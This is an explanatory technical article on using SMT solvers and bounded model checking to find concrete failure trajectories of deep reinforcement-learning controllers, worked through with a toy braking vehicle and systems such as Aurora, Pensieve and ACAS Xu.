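# Finding concrete failure trajectories of deep reinforcement-learning controllers with SMT solvers

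## The controller, its environment and the question put to the solver

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, by trial and error, to control something. Researchers have used it to set the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet, choose the resolution of the next few seconds of a video stream, order the jobs in a data centre, and control simulated cars and robots. In several of these fields, the trained controllers match or beat rules that experts wrote by hand. People can read those rules, but nobody can tell by looking at a network's numerical weights whether some situation will lead it to take a dangerous action. One way to find out is to write the network and its environment as constraints on numbers. A program called an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints and end in a failure.

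Training proceeds in discrete time steps. At step t the network receives a description of the current situation, the state s_t, and computes an action a_t. The environment, which is everything outside the network, responds, and the training program works out a reward r_t, a number that is high when things go well. The program then adjusts the weights so as to raise the expected discounted return

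R = E[Σ γ^t · r_t],

where E stands for the average over chance events and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training leaves behind a policy network, a function from observed states to actions. In use it runs again and again, and each action changes what the network receives next. Controller and environment taken together form a closed loop.

### What a good average leaves out

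A controller can have a high average return and still fail disastrously on rare occasions. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid over 300,000 episodes to stand without falling, where an episode is one run from start to finish. The trained controller still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. If an episode's return lies between 0 and 1, and a fall wipes out the whole return, falls at this rate lower the average by less than 0.00001, too little to notice on a training curve. A tester who ran 10,000 episodes would have about a 90% chance of seeing no falls.

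To be confident that the failure rate is below some ε, one generally needs at least 1/ε test episodes. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that judges the harm of one at-fault accident to be greater than the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If the company relied on random testing alone, it would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to justify putting it on the road.

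That arithmetic also holds only if the test conditions resemble those of actual use, and for many controllers they don't. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Internet traffic controllers, which developers train on emulated networks and then expect to work on real ones, where routes change and new senders appear. The usual theory of generalization in machine learning covers new samples from the training conditions and gives no guarantee when the conditions differ much. Whether or not they differ, tests can expose flaws but cannot establish that there are none.

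### A query about one evaluation of the network

A network verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its input, and a condition Q on its output. The solver searches for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. Q is the negation of the property the designer wants, so any solution violates that property.

The solver returns SAT if such an input exists, along with concrete numbers for it. It returns UNSAT if none exists, which means the requirement holds for every input that P allows. When P allows infinitely many inputs, no amount of testing can establish this.

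Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate the query with a toy network that has two inputs, two hidden layers and one output. The hidden layers use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The output is required to be positive for every input, so P places no limit on the inputs and Q is the condition that the output is at most 0. The answer is SAT. For example, the input (1, 1) gives 4 and 0 in the first hidden layer, 0 and 9 in the second, and an output of −18. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the returned input.

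### A braking vehicle

A made-up vehicle, small enough for pencil and paper, brings out what a query of this kind does not cover. The vehicle approaches an obstacle at distance d with speed v, the distance that it covers in one step. The policy network has a single ReLU, receives only the distance, and outputs an amount of braking:

N(d) = ReLU(3 − d).

Beyond distance 3 it does not brake at all; inside that distance it brakes harder the closer the obstacle is. Each step changes the two quantities as follows, with d' and v' for the new values:

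d' = d − v
v' = v − N(d)

The vehicle starts with d somewhere in [5, 6] and v somewhere in [1, 2]. It has crashed if d is at most 0.

A reasonable-looking requirement on the network alone is that it brakes by at least 1 whenever the obstacle is within distance 2. In the corresponding query, P is 0 < d ≤ 2 and Q is N(d) < 1. The query is UNSAT because 3 − d is at least 1 for every such d, so the network meets the requirement.

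Yet this does not show whether the vehicle hits the obstacle. Braking by 1 stops a vehicle moving at speed 1 but not one moving at speed 2, and the network cannot adjust for the difference because v is not one of its inputs. Whether a given output is good enough depends on how fast the vehicle arrives, which depends on where it started and what the network did on the way. Any crash therefore results from the closed loop of network and vehicle, and an engineer could not find it by examining N alone, however thoroughly.

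The loop therefore needs its own description, and *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) uses a standard one, the transition system. It has a set of states, a condition I(x) that picks out the allowed initial states, and a transition relation T(x, x') that holds when state x' may follow state x, once the neural network has acted and the environment has responded. For the vehicle, x is the pair (d, v), I is the box of starting values, and T is the pair of equations above. Those equations give every state exactly one successor, but real environments usually allow more than one. For example, after a sender on the Internet raises its rate, it may lose many packets or none, and T has to allow both. T may also allow steps that could never happen, in which case the solver can return a trajectory that is not a real failure.

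Requirements on this loop can cover its behavior over time. A safety property is a requirement that the system never reaches a bad state. Let B(x) mark the bad states, here those with d ≤ 0. A counterexample trajectory is a finite sequence x₁, …, xₙ such that I(x₁) holds, T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) holds for each consecutive pair, and B holds for at least one of the states.

A liveness property demands that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of a run can break such a demand by itself, because the good event might still come. The counterexample that solvers look for is a loop: the sequence starts in an allowed initial state, contains no good state, and ends in a state that it has already visited, so that the system can go round for ever. (An endless run that never repeats a state and never reaches a good one also breaks the property, but a search over sequences of limited length cannot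 find it.)

Designers often have to choose whether to state a requirement as a safety property or a liveness property. For example, Aurora, a policy network that adjusts the sending rate of an Internet connection, should slow down when it loses many packets. Eliyahu and colleagues state this requirement both ways. The safety property requires Aurora to lower the rate immediately, while the liveness property requires only that it eventually does so. A controller that lowers the rate after a delay therefore violates the safety property but satisfies the liveness property.

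Here is one run of the vehicle, from d = 6 and v = 1:

| State | Distance d | Speed v | Braking N(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| x₄ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| x₅ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x₆ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₇ | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| x₈ | 3 | −4 | 0 |

The vehicle stops one unit short of the obstacle, at x₆. The equations allow negative speeds, so the brake then pushes the vehicle backward, and from x₈ on it moves back 4 units per step. Since d never falls to 0, the run remains safe at every later step.

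It is also only one of infinitely many starts, and it has the slowest speed the box allows. Running more starts would still be testing. The solver must determine whether any start in the box leads to a state with d ≤ 0 under the two equations.

### Single bad inputs and whole trajectories

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses this distinction to divide the field into step-wise verification, which examines one evaluation of the policy network over a range of inputs, and multi-step verification, which examines how the network and environment interact over time. For a robot with a laser range sensor, the survey gives the step-wise requirement that the network never selects "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor noise within a given bound, and the multi-step requirement that no run from a given set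 of starting positions ever reaches a collision.

Neither result implies the other. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every single step and still fail over a long run, because small errors add up. The opposite case, in which a policy violates a single-step requirement but the run stays safe, gets less attention. Extending the braking requirement from distance 2 to distance 2.5 changes the solver's answer to SAT, with the violation at d = 2.5, where the network brakes by only 0.5. But a vehicle that starts at distance 5.5 with speed 1 passes through that state and never gets closer to the obstacle than 1. A single violating input may do no harm, or the loop may never reach it. A counterexample trajectory is stronger evidence because it begins in an allowed initial state and reaches the failure by steps that T permits.

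Most of the available tools are nevertheless step-wise. In the survey's table of tools, all but one of the formal methods are step-wise, including Marabou, the solver used in the two systems that first searched for trajectories of deep reinforcement-learning controllers. The multi-step reasoning in those systems comes from how the query is built.

### From Reluplex to whiRL

The solver side of this work goes back to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which extended the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs directly. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer and 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, an early prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks, which did not learn by trial and error, took up less than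 3 megabytes and stood in for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes that developers had computed by solving a decision problem. Given the position, heading and speed of another aircraft, they output one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Previous certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to prove that the networks contain no faults.

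They checked ten requirements, each concerning a single advisory at a single moment. Two required that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the other aircraft directly ahead, and both held on all 42 networks to which they applied. For another requirement, checked on a single network, the solver returned SAT.

Five years later, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyzed the prototype in closed loop, working backward from unsafe states. Between steps 60 and 71 of one encounter in the paper, the networks advise a weak right turn, then a strong one from step 69, while the distance between the aircraft shrinks by more than half. The earlier Reluplex results still hold, because no requirement on its list implied that a whole sequence of advisories would keep two aircraft apart.

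In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) applied solvers to deep reinforcement learning, to their knowledge for the first time. Their tool, Verily, came with full multi-step definitions of initial states, successor states, bad states and loops, but they ran every check at depth k = 2, that is, on sequences of two states.

Their test of Custard, another controller for Internet sending rates, shows how little of the loop such a check involves. Custard's input is a short history of network measurements. Kazak and colleagues checked whether Custard could get stuck forever at a rate far below the link's capacity. They searched for a history in which every entry is the same, no data is lost, and the neural network's output is "no change". With such a history, every later input would be identical, so the solver needs to consider only one evaluation of the neural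 network to find an endless failure. The solver returned UNSAT after about a minute. Eliyahu and colleagues, a team that shares three authors with the Verily paper, later wrote that Verily's results "boil down to traditional one-shot DNN verification".

Their own 2021 tool, whiRL, goes further by chaining k copies of the policy network, so that one query covers k successive states. It accepts only deterministic policies. For controllers that output probabilities and draw their actions at random, such as the video-streaming controller Pensieve, Eliyahu and colleagues trained a variant that always takes the option with the highest score. A user of whiRL supplies the network, lower and upper bounds for each input, the initial states, the bad or good states, the depth k, and the transition relation. Eliyahu and colleagues consider the transition relation the hardest of these to define, because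 it has to capture how the environment may respond to the network's actions.

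## Describing the environment so that found trajectories could happen

A whiRL query describes the Internet, or brakes, only through the user's bounds, the initial states I and the transition relation T. If these constraints leave out a law of physics, the solver may return a trajectory that breaks it. If they include a restriction that the real environment doesn't have, the solver may miss a real failure.

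### Three controllers and their surroundings

Eliyahu and colleagues define a state as one complete input to the policy network. The state space of a network with n inputs is then an n-dimensional box, [l₁, u₁] × … × [lₙ, uₙ], where any bound may be infinite. This definition is convenient because the inputs are already variables in the query, but it leaves out anything the network does not receive. The braking network receives the distance d but not the speed v, so the vehicle's state is defined as the pair (d, v). If the state were d alone, T would have to allow every next distance that some speed could produce, and the solver could choose a new speed at each step.

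Aurora, the controller of Internet sending rates, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, designed it to receive three statistics for each recent interval of time:

- The latency gradient is the speed at which the packets' delay is changing.
- The latency ratio is the mean delay in the interval divided by the lowest mean delay of any interval so far.
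- The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged, so a sender that loses half its packets has a sending ratio of 2.

They wanted the controller to work on links unlike those it had trained on, so they avoided absolute figures that differ from link to link, such as the delay in milliseconds.

Eliyahu and colleagues use a history of ten intervals, which makes 30 inputs. As Amir and colleagues point out, neither ratio can fall below 1, and this supplies lower bounds for 20 of them. If the current state is the history (h₁, …, h₁₀), from oldest to newest, then the next state must be

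(h₂, …, h₁₀, w).

The oldest entry drops out, the other nine shift by one place, and w holds the three statistics the environment produces in response to the network's action. So T fixes 27 of the 30 numbers in the next state exactly.

T can constrain the other three inputs very little. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the network's output determines the sending rate in the newest entry, but none of the three statistics is the rate, and the state doesn't include the link's capacity either. T therefore cannot contain a rule such as "when the rate exceeds the capacity, packets get lost". Jay and colleagues note that what happens next depends on the link's capacity and on other senders, neither of which the controller can observe. In their design the history also lags slightly behind the actions, because acknowledgements take time to come back. A transition relation over these inputs must leave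 w almost unconstrained to describe this behaviour accurately.

Eliyahu and colleagues set I = true for the initial states, so a trajectory may begin with any history within the bounds. Their reason is that a congestion controller should cope with any starting point.

Pensieve, the video-streaming controller, allows a much tighter description. It downloads a video in four-second chunks and chooses a bitrate for each. Its inputs are the last chunk's bitrate, the seconds of video in the playback buffer, the download times and throughputs of recent chunks, the available sizes of the next chunk, and the number of chunks remaining. Under T, the histories shift by one, as in Aurora, and the number of remaining chunks falls by one. The last chunk's bitrate and size in the new state must match the bitrate that the network chose in the old state. The initial states match the start of a real viewing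 session, with exactly one chunk downloaded, at the default bitrate, and every older entry in the history set to 0.

Their list of conditions for T does not mention the playback buffer, although its next value follows from the download time. While a chunk is downloading for τ seconds, the viewer uses up to τ seconds of buffered video, and the finished chunk then adds four. With b for the old buffer and b' for the new one, and ignoring any upper limit on its size, the rule is

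b' = ReLU(b − τ) + 4.

Without this rule, the buffer could jump from 4 seconds to 40 between two neighboring states. The most complex operation in the rule is a ReLU, so a solver built for ReLU networks could handle it exactly.

DeepRM is a controller that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Describing its environment mostly means tracking the job queue and resource use. If the network schedules a job, the job leaves the queue and takes up processor time and memory. If the network waits, the queue stays the same and only resource use changes. An engineer can write most of this down exactly, but not which new jobs will arrive.

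### What a permissive transition relation does to the two answers

When the exact relation is too complicated, Eliyahu and colleagues make T an over-approximation, which allows every real behavior and possibly some impossible ones. If T(x, x') is false, x' cannot follow x, but T(x, x') being true doesn't guarantee that it can.

When T allows every real trajectory along with some impossible ones, an UNSAT answer still holds for the real system. If no allowed sequence of the searched length contains a bad state, no real trajectory of that length does either. A SAT answer may not hold, because the solver may have found a spurious counterexample, a trajectory that satisfies every constraint in the query but cannot occur in the real system.

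If T is exact, meaning that it is true precisely when x' can follow x, every trajectory the solver returns is a genuine run of the modeled system. This holds even when a state has several possible successors. In an example from Eliyahu and colleagues, the environment responds to a positive network output by raising each of two inputs by some amount between 0 and 1/2. T allows every increase in that range, and none is spurious because the environment can produce them all.

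The braking vehicle shows how little it takes to produce one. Keep the starting distance between 5 and 6, but limit the starting speed to between 1 and 1.4. Suppose that the engineer isn't sure how far the vehicle travels in one step and allows up to 0.3 of extra distance:

d − v − 0.3 ≤ d' ≤ d − v
v' = v − ReLU(3 − d)

The solver can now return a crash in four states. The exact equations, started from the same point, give a different run:

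| State | d and v when T allows 0.3 extra | d and v under the exact T |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5, 1.4 | 5, 1.4 |
| x₂ | 3.3, 1.4 | 3.6, 1.4 |
| x₃ | 1.6, 1.4 | 2.2, 1.4 |
| x₄ | −0.1, 0 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| x₅ | (already crashed) | 0.2, −1.6 |
| x₆ | | 1.8, −4.4 |

Under the exact equations the vehicle comes within 0.2 of the obstacle and then moves away. A little algebra shows that every other start in the narrowed box is safe as well. Let a be the first distance below 3. The speed up to that point is still the starting speed v, so the next distance is a − v, and the speed drops to v − (3 − a). The distance after that is

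(a − v) − (v − 3 + a) = 3 − 2v,

whatever a was. By then the speed is 2a − 6, which is negative, so the vehicle gets no closer. The smallest distance in any run is therefore 3 − 2v, which is at least 0.2 when v is at most 1.4.

If T allows up to e of extra distance per step, the same calculation gives a smallest possible distance of 0.2 − 2e. Extra distance lost earlier in the approach makes no difference, because the network reacts to distance and starts braking sooner. The solver would still find no crash for any e below 0.1, but an allowance of 0.3 is too large. A permissive T can therefore be good enough for a proof if its slack is smaller than the system's safety margin.

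### Could a network have produced this history?

Aurora's unrestricted initial states are as suspect as the extra 0.3. One requirement that Eliyahu and colleagues check concerns links with shallow buffers, which drop excess packets instead of queueing them. This requirement applies to states where all ten latency ratios are between 1.00 and 1.01 and all ten sending ratios are at least 2.

A single entry of this kind is easy to explain. Jay and colleagues ran a test on a link whose capacity switched between 20 and 40 megabits per second every five seconds. If the capacity falls to 20 while the controller is sending at 40, the link loses half the packets, and with almost no buffer, the delay hardly rises.

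Ten such entries in a row also depend on what the sender did. When Aurora's output a is negative, it divides its current rate by 1 + 0.025·|a|. An output of −1 after the first bad interval would have lowered the rate from 40 to about 39, and the sending ratio from 2 to about 1.95. If the capacity stays at 20, a history of ten sending ratios of at least 2 can arise only if the controller failed to slow down during those ten intervals. With I = true, the query does not check whether this network would have behaved that way. Other causes, such as a capacity that keeps falling, could produce the same history, but then the trajectory depends on those causes being possible.

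An engineer could partly close this gap by starting the search from an ordinary history and requiring at least ten transitions, so that every entry in the last state is a response to a decision within the trajectory. That requires a search to depth 11, which Eliyahu and colleagues could not reach in 24 hours on their slowest query. Even then, w would be almost unconstrained unless the engineer also added the rate and the capacity to the state.

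The statistics within a history can also be inconsistent with one another. To describe excellent conditions, Eliyahu and colleagues allow latency gradients from −0.01 to 0.01 and latency ratios from 1.00 to 1.01. On a link with a lowest delay of 50 milliseconds and intervals of the same length, a gradient of 0.01 means that the delay grows by half a millisecond per interval. If the gradient stays at 0.01 for all ten intervals, the last mean delay is 4.5 milliseconds above the first, and the latency ratio is at least 1.09. A history with ten gradients of 0.01 and ten ratios near 1 is within the allowed ranges, but no steadily rising delay could produce it. A linear constraint between neighboring entries would exclude it, once the engineer fixes the interval length as a multiple of the lowest delay.

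None of this weakens an UNSAT answer. A requirement that holds from every conceivable history also holds from every real one, so setting I = true gives the strongest possible proof. However, a counterexample found with I = true needs more checking than one from Pensieve, whose initial states resemble the start of a real session.

### Products and curves

Solvers such as Marabou accept only linear and piecewise-linear constraints, those made of straight pieces like the ReLU. Many environments do not oblige. In Pensieve, throughput is chunk size divided by download time, so that

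throughput × download time = chunk size.

When throughput and download time are both variables, their product is non-linear. Eliyahu and colleagues avoided this by fixing one of the two. Amir and colleagues, who later worked on the same controller, set the download times in the history to a constant and tried the 111 values from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. If the time is 8 seconds, for example, the throughput is the size divided by 8.

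Whereas a permissive T adds impossible behaviors, fixing a variable removes real ones. A trajectory found with a fixed variable respects the relation between throughput and download time, but an UNSAT answer covers only the cases that the engineer tried. Those cases do not include a history in which one chunk took 5 seconds and the next took 9, or a constant download time of 4.05 seconds. Amir and colleagues accordingly describe their proof for Pensieve as holding under certain realistic assumptions. The same queries are permissive about the number of remaining chunks, which is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and can take any value in that range. A description can therefore be too narrow in one variable and too wide in another, in which case neither SAT nor UNSAT carries over to the real system without further argument.

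A different approach keeps all the variables free and encloses the non-linear relation between straight lines. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, apply it to systems whose equations contain sines, logarithms, powers and products. Their algorithm first breaks a complicated equation into small ones. For instance, it turns

f = sin(x² + y − log z)

into the chain p = x², q = p + y, r = log z, s = q − r, f = sin s. The additions and subtractions are already linear. Each remaining equation contains a curve in a single variable, which is easy to enclose. Products and quotients fit the same pattern after a change of form: for positive numbers, x·y = exp(log x + log y) and x/y = exp(log x − log y). Pensieve's throughput could be treated in this way as well.

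The algorithm then replaces each curve with an upper and a lower bound made of straight segments. Where a curve bends downward, like the sine between 0 and 1, a segment joining two points of the curve lies below it, and a tangent lies above it. Where a curve bends upward, the reverse is true. OVERT also shifts both bounds slightly outward to protect against rounding errors.

One of their examples is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. With their values for its mass, length, gravity and time step, the angle θ and the angular velocity ω change as follows, where u is the torque that the network chooses:

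θ' = θ + 0.1·ω
ω' = ω + 0.2·sin θ + 0.8·u

Only the sine is a problem. OVERT replaces it with a new variable s and requires s to lie between the two bounds at θ. For angles between 0 and 1 radian, the simplest enclosure has one segment on each side:

0.841·θ ≤ s ≤ 0.041 + 0.878·θ.

At θ = 0.5 the true sine is about 0.479, while the enclosure allows any value from about 0.421 to 0.479. The solver can therefore assign a next angular velocity up to 0.012 lower than the true one. This discrepancy is analogous to the vehicle's extra 0.3.

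More segments reduce the slack. Sidrane and colleagues place the break points to minimize the area between bound and curve, which here requires the slope of the curve at each break point to equal the slope of the line joining the two neighboring points. With two segments in the lower bound between 0 and 1, the break falls at about θ = 0.571, and the largest gap below the sine shrinks from 0.060 to about 0.016. Their experiments used enough segments to keep the relative error below 2%. Extra segments make the solver's problem larger, but the researchers found that its running time depended much more on the size of the network than on the number of segments.

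An enclosure is valid only over the interval it was computed for. At each step, OVERT therefore has to compute a range of states that the system might have reached and build new bounds for that range. The wider the range, the looser the bounds. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes this kind of compounding as a basic difficulty of closed loops, because each output of the network influences its next input, so overestimating the range at one step affects later steps too.

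Engineers could instead fit a simple model to data from the environment and give it to the solver. But as Sidrane and colleagues point out, a fitted model that is too high in some places and too low in others is not an over-approximation, so finding no counterexamples in the model doesn't prove anything about the original system. A counterexample found in such a model might also be spurious.

### Replaying a trajectory and searching again

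The simplest test of a SAT answer is to run the original system from the state x₁ that the solver returned. For the vehicle, this exposes the problem after one step, when the solver's trajectory has d = 3.3 and the simulator has d = 3.6. The difference of 0.3 must come from the allowance in T. Sidrane and colleagues suggest replaying OVERT's results in the same way, and they expect the solver's trajectory and the replayed one to differ very little because their bounds are tight. Their experiments hardly test that expectation. The only real counterexamples they report come from a simulated car that had to reach a goal within ten steps, and every run from its starting set fails, so any starting state in the set would have given a real counterexample.

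Replaying a trajectory takes more work when the environment can respond in several ways. The simulator has to give Aurora the same initial history, then delay and drop packets so that each new entry in the history matches the solver's. Since the trajectory contains only statistics, the tester must separately search for a capacity, a buffer size and a pattern of competing traffic that would produce them. Failing to find such settings after a few attempts does not prove that none exist.

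If the solver searched a modified network, the tester also has to replay the trajectory on the original network before attributing the failure to it. Aurora's original network uses the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function that Marabou does not support, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLUs and retrained the controller. The new version earned similar rewards but could still act differently from the original in some states.

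If replay shows that a trajectory is spurious, the requirement may still be false, because the same query may have other solutions. The engineer has to find the step that could not happen, add a constraint that excludes it, and search again. Edmund Clarke and colleagues described this loop in 2000 and called it counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

The new constraint should rule out more than the single trajectory in the table. If the engineer excludes only that one, the solver can return another that starts at distance 5.01, then one at 5.02, and so on indefinitely. If measurements show that the vehicle never travels more than 0.05 beyond the expected distance in one step, the engineer can replace 0.3 with 0.05 in T. This raises the smallest possible distance to 0.1, which removes all the spurious crashes, so the solver next returns UNSAT. But if the measurements are wrong and the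 vehicle can slide by 0.3 on a wet road, the new constraint excludes real crashes, including the trajectory that looked spurious.

Amir and colleagues automate a coarser version in whiRL 2.0, the successor to whiRL. The user marks inputs that seem irrelevant to a requirement, and the tool ignores their actual values. For Aurora, these might be the five oldest entries of the history. Each state of the simplified system stands for many original states, and one simplified state can follow another if any original state behind the second can follow any original state behind the first. If the solver returns UNSAT, the requirement also holds for the original description. If it returns a spurious counterexample, whiRL 2.0 goes back to the full query instead of restoring the ignored inputs a few at a time. This takes extra computing time but doesn't make the final answer less reliable.

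### When the simulator is wrong

A replay compares the solver's trajectory with a simulator, but the simulator is itself a description of the environment and can be wrong. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora in a simulator with link delays between 50 and 500 milliseconds. It then performed poorly on links with a 1-millisecond delay in an emulator that processes real packets. The training simulator left out the noise of around 1 millisecond that packet processing adds to the delay. An extra millisecond raises the latency ratio by about 2% on a 50-millisecond link, but can double it on a 1-millisecond link even without congestion.

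If a solver returned a trajectory with such jumps in delay, a tester could not reproduce them in the training simulator and would dismiss a real failure as spurious. The same would happen with the sudden halving of capacity discussed above, because every link in the simulator has constant capacity and a single sender. Everett lists other cases in which small uncertainties absent from training badly degraded a learned controller.

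An inaccurate description of the environment can also make the solver report a violation that could not happen. The vehicle's equations let the brake push it backward, which a real brake cannot do. Suppose a second requirement forbids the vehicle to end up more than 10 units from the obstacle, because another car is behind it. Continuing the exact run in the table gives distances of 6.2 and then 11.8, so the solver would return this run as a violation. A simulator written from the same two equations would produce the same states. The real vehicle would have stopped 0.2 from the obstacle and stayed there. Changing the second equation to v' = ReLU(v − N(d)) removes the false alarm, but someone has to know how brakes work or watch a real vehicle stop to notice that the change is needed.

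## Turning a search over several steps into one query

A solver such as Marabou answers questions about one evaluation of a network, but a crash builds up over several. Eliyahu and colleagues close this gap with bounded model checking (BMC), an established method in formal verification. It considers only runs with a set number of states k, called the depth, so that a question about the future of the system becomes a finite list of constraints. For a safety property the query is

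∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ)),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The three parts spell out what a counterexample trajectory is: an allowed initial state, k − 1 permitted transitions, and at least one bad state. At depth 1 there are no transitions, and what remains, I(x₁) ∧ B(x₁), concerns a single evaluation of the network.

Any of the k states may be the bad one, so a query at depth 5 also covers crashes at x₄, provided that the run can continue after the crash. If the engineer writes T so that a crashed vehicle has no next state, no sequence of five states contains a crash at x₄, and the depth-5 query misses it. Eliyahu and colleagues recommend starting with a small k and raising it as time and computing resources permit. If the engineer skips no depth, this approach avoids the problem, and the first counterexample found is as short as possible.

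### The vehicle crashes at depth 4

Let the braking vehicle start with any speed up to 2 again, and let bᵢ be the amount by which its network brakes in state xᵢ. The query at depth 4 then consists of these constraints:

| Part of the query | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Initial state | 5 ≤ d₁ ≤ 6 and 1 ≤ v₁ ≤ 2 |
| Network | b₁ = ReLU(3 − d₁), b₂ = ReLU(3 − d₂), b₃ = ReLU(3 − d₃) |
| First transition | d₂ = d₁ − v₁, v₂ = v₁ − b₁ |
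| Second transition | d₃ = d₂ − v₂, v₃ = v₂ − b₂ |
| Third transition | d₄ = d₃ − v₃, v₄ = v₃ − b₃ |
| Bad state | d₁ ≤ 0 or d₂ ≤ 0 or d₃ ≤ 0 or d₄ ≤ 0 |

There are eleven unknowns and nine equations, so d₁ and v₁ determine everything else.

Depths 1 to 3 are UNSAT. The first distance, d₁, is at least 5, and the second, d₂, is at least 5 − 2 = 3. The network does not brake at distances of 3 or more, so the vehicle reaches x₃ at its original speed, with d₃ = d₁ − 2v₁, which is at least 1.

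One more step at the same speed gives d₄ = d₁ − 3v₁, and this can be as low as −1. The answer at depth 4 is therefore SAT. The solver returns one value for each variable, in no particular order, and the engineer (or a script) groups the values by their index to recover the trajectory:

| State | Distance d | Speed v | Braking b |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
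| x₄ | −1 | 0 | |

At x₃ the network brakes by 2, twice the amount set by the single-step requirement for distances within 2. That is enough to stop the vehicle, but the vehicle travels another 2 units before the new speed takes effect, and it has only 1 unit left.

The solver could have returned many other trajectories. Any start with d₁ ≤ 3v₁ crashes by the fourth state, and these starts fill a triangle covering a sixth of the box. At depth 5, the solver can also find starts where the vehicle brakes earlier but still not hard enough. For speeds of 1.5 and above, the fifth distance is 3 − 2v₁, which is zero or negative, so half of the box leads to a crash. Fixing only the crashes possible at depth 4 would leave two thirds of the dangerous starts.

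### One large network made of k small ones

A Marabou query consists of one network, an input condition P and an output condition Q. whiRL puts a BMC query into this form by placing k copies of the policy network side by side and treating them as one network N′. The copies have identical weights and no connections between them. N′ has k times as many inputs as the policy network, one full set for each state. P requires the first set to satisfy I and each later set to follow from the one before it according to T. For a safety property, Q requires at least one of the k states to be bad.

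P has to mention outputs as well as inputs, because the next state depends on what the network did in the current one. Marabou and many other verifiers allow this. Eliyahu and colleagues demonstrate it on their toy network with two inputs, here p and q, and one output y. Both inputs stay between −1 and 1, and the environment raises or lowers them according to the sign of the output. The link between the first two copies is

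y₁ > 0 → (p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₁ + 1/2) ∧ (q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ q₁ + 1/2)
y₁ ≤ 0 → (p₁ − 1/2 ≤ p₂ ≤ p₁) ∧ (q₁ − 1/2 ≤ q₂ ≤ q₁),

where the arrow means "if … then". The designer wants the output to stay below 10. At depth 3 the combined network has six inputs and three outputs, and Q is y₁ ≥ 10 or y₂ ≥ 10 or y₃ ≥ 10. The paper doesn't give the answer, but some algebra with the network's weights shows that the output never exceeds 4 for any input. The query is therefore UNSAT at every depth, and the links between the copies play no part in that result.

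The vehicle's query needs only three copies of the network for four states, since a crash depends on distance alone. Aurora's query also needs a copy for the last state, because one of its bad states combines a history of heavy packet loss with a decision not to slow down, and that decision depends on the network's output. Amir and colleagues therefore count the output as part of the state.

Writing such constraints by hand for every depth is tedious. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) introduces a small scripting language, DRLP, in which x[i] stands for the whole i-th state and y[i] for the network's output for that state. The user writes the transition rule once, inside a loop over i. Their tool, Reinfier, expands the loop, copies the network k times and passes the result to an existing verifier, starting at k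 = 1.

VNN-LIB, the query format that many verifiers share, originally allowed only one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge the copies of the network into a single model file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that a solver given the merged file cannot share bounds between copies of the same network, and that the merged file is not the one the deployed system runs. The new version of the format lets a query declare several networks and mark one as equal to another.

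Other methods avoid the combined query. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) describes one that computes the exact set of possible network outputs at each step and uses it as the starting point for the next. In a comparison on three controllers, this method could be much faster than BMC with Reluplex. For a pendulum controller, it found a counterexample at step 51 after about half an hour.

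### Overlapping histories

Aurora's network has 30 inputs, so ten copies have 300. Most of these are repeats, because each new state brings in only three new statistics. A sequence of k states therefore contains

30 + 3(k − 1)

different input numbers, which is 57 at depth 10. The ten histories are really ten views of one recording that is 19 intervals long.

Amir and colleagues build this overlap into their queries to narrow the search. A single measurement can appear in up to ten successive histories, so if the solver deduces that the measurement cannot exceed 1.2 in one copy, the same limit holds in all the others. However, the overlap does not reduce the number of ReLUs. Aurora's network has 48, so ten copies have 480.

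### Searching for a loop

For a liveness property, the solver looks for a loop that contains no good state. With G(x) marking the good states and ¬ meaning "not", Eliyahu and colleagues use the query

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) ∧ (xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁).

The last bracket closes the loop, which the system can repeat indefinitely as long as the environment keeps responding in the same way. The repeated state counts twice toward the depth, so the shortest loop, a state that leads back to itself, appears at depth 2.

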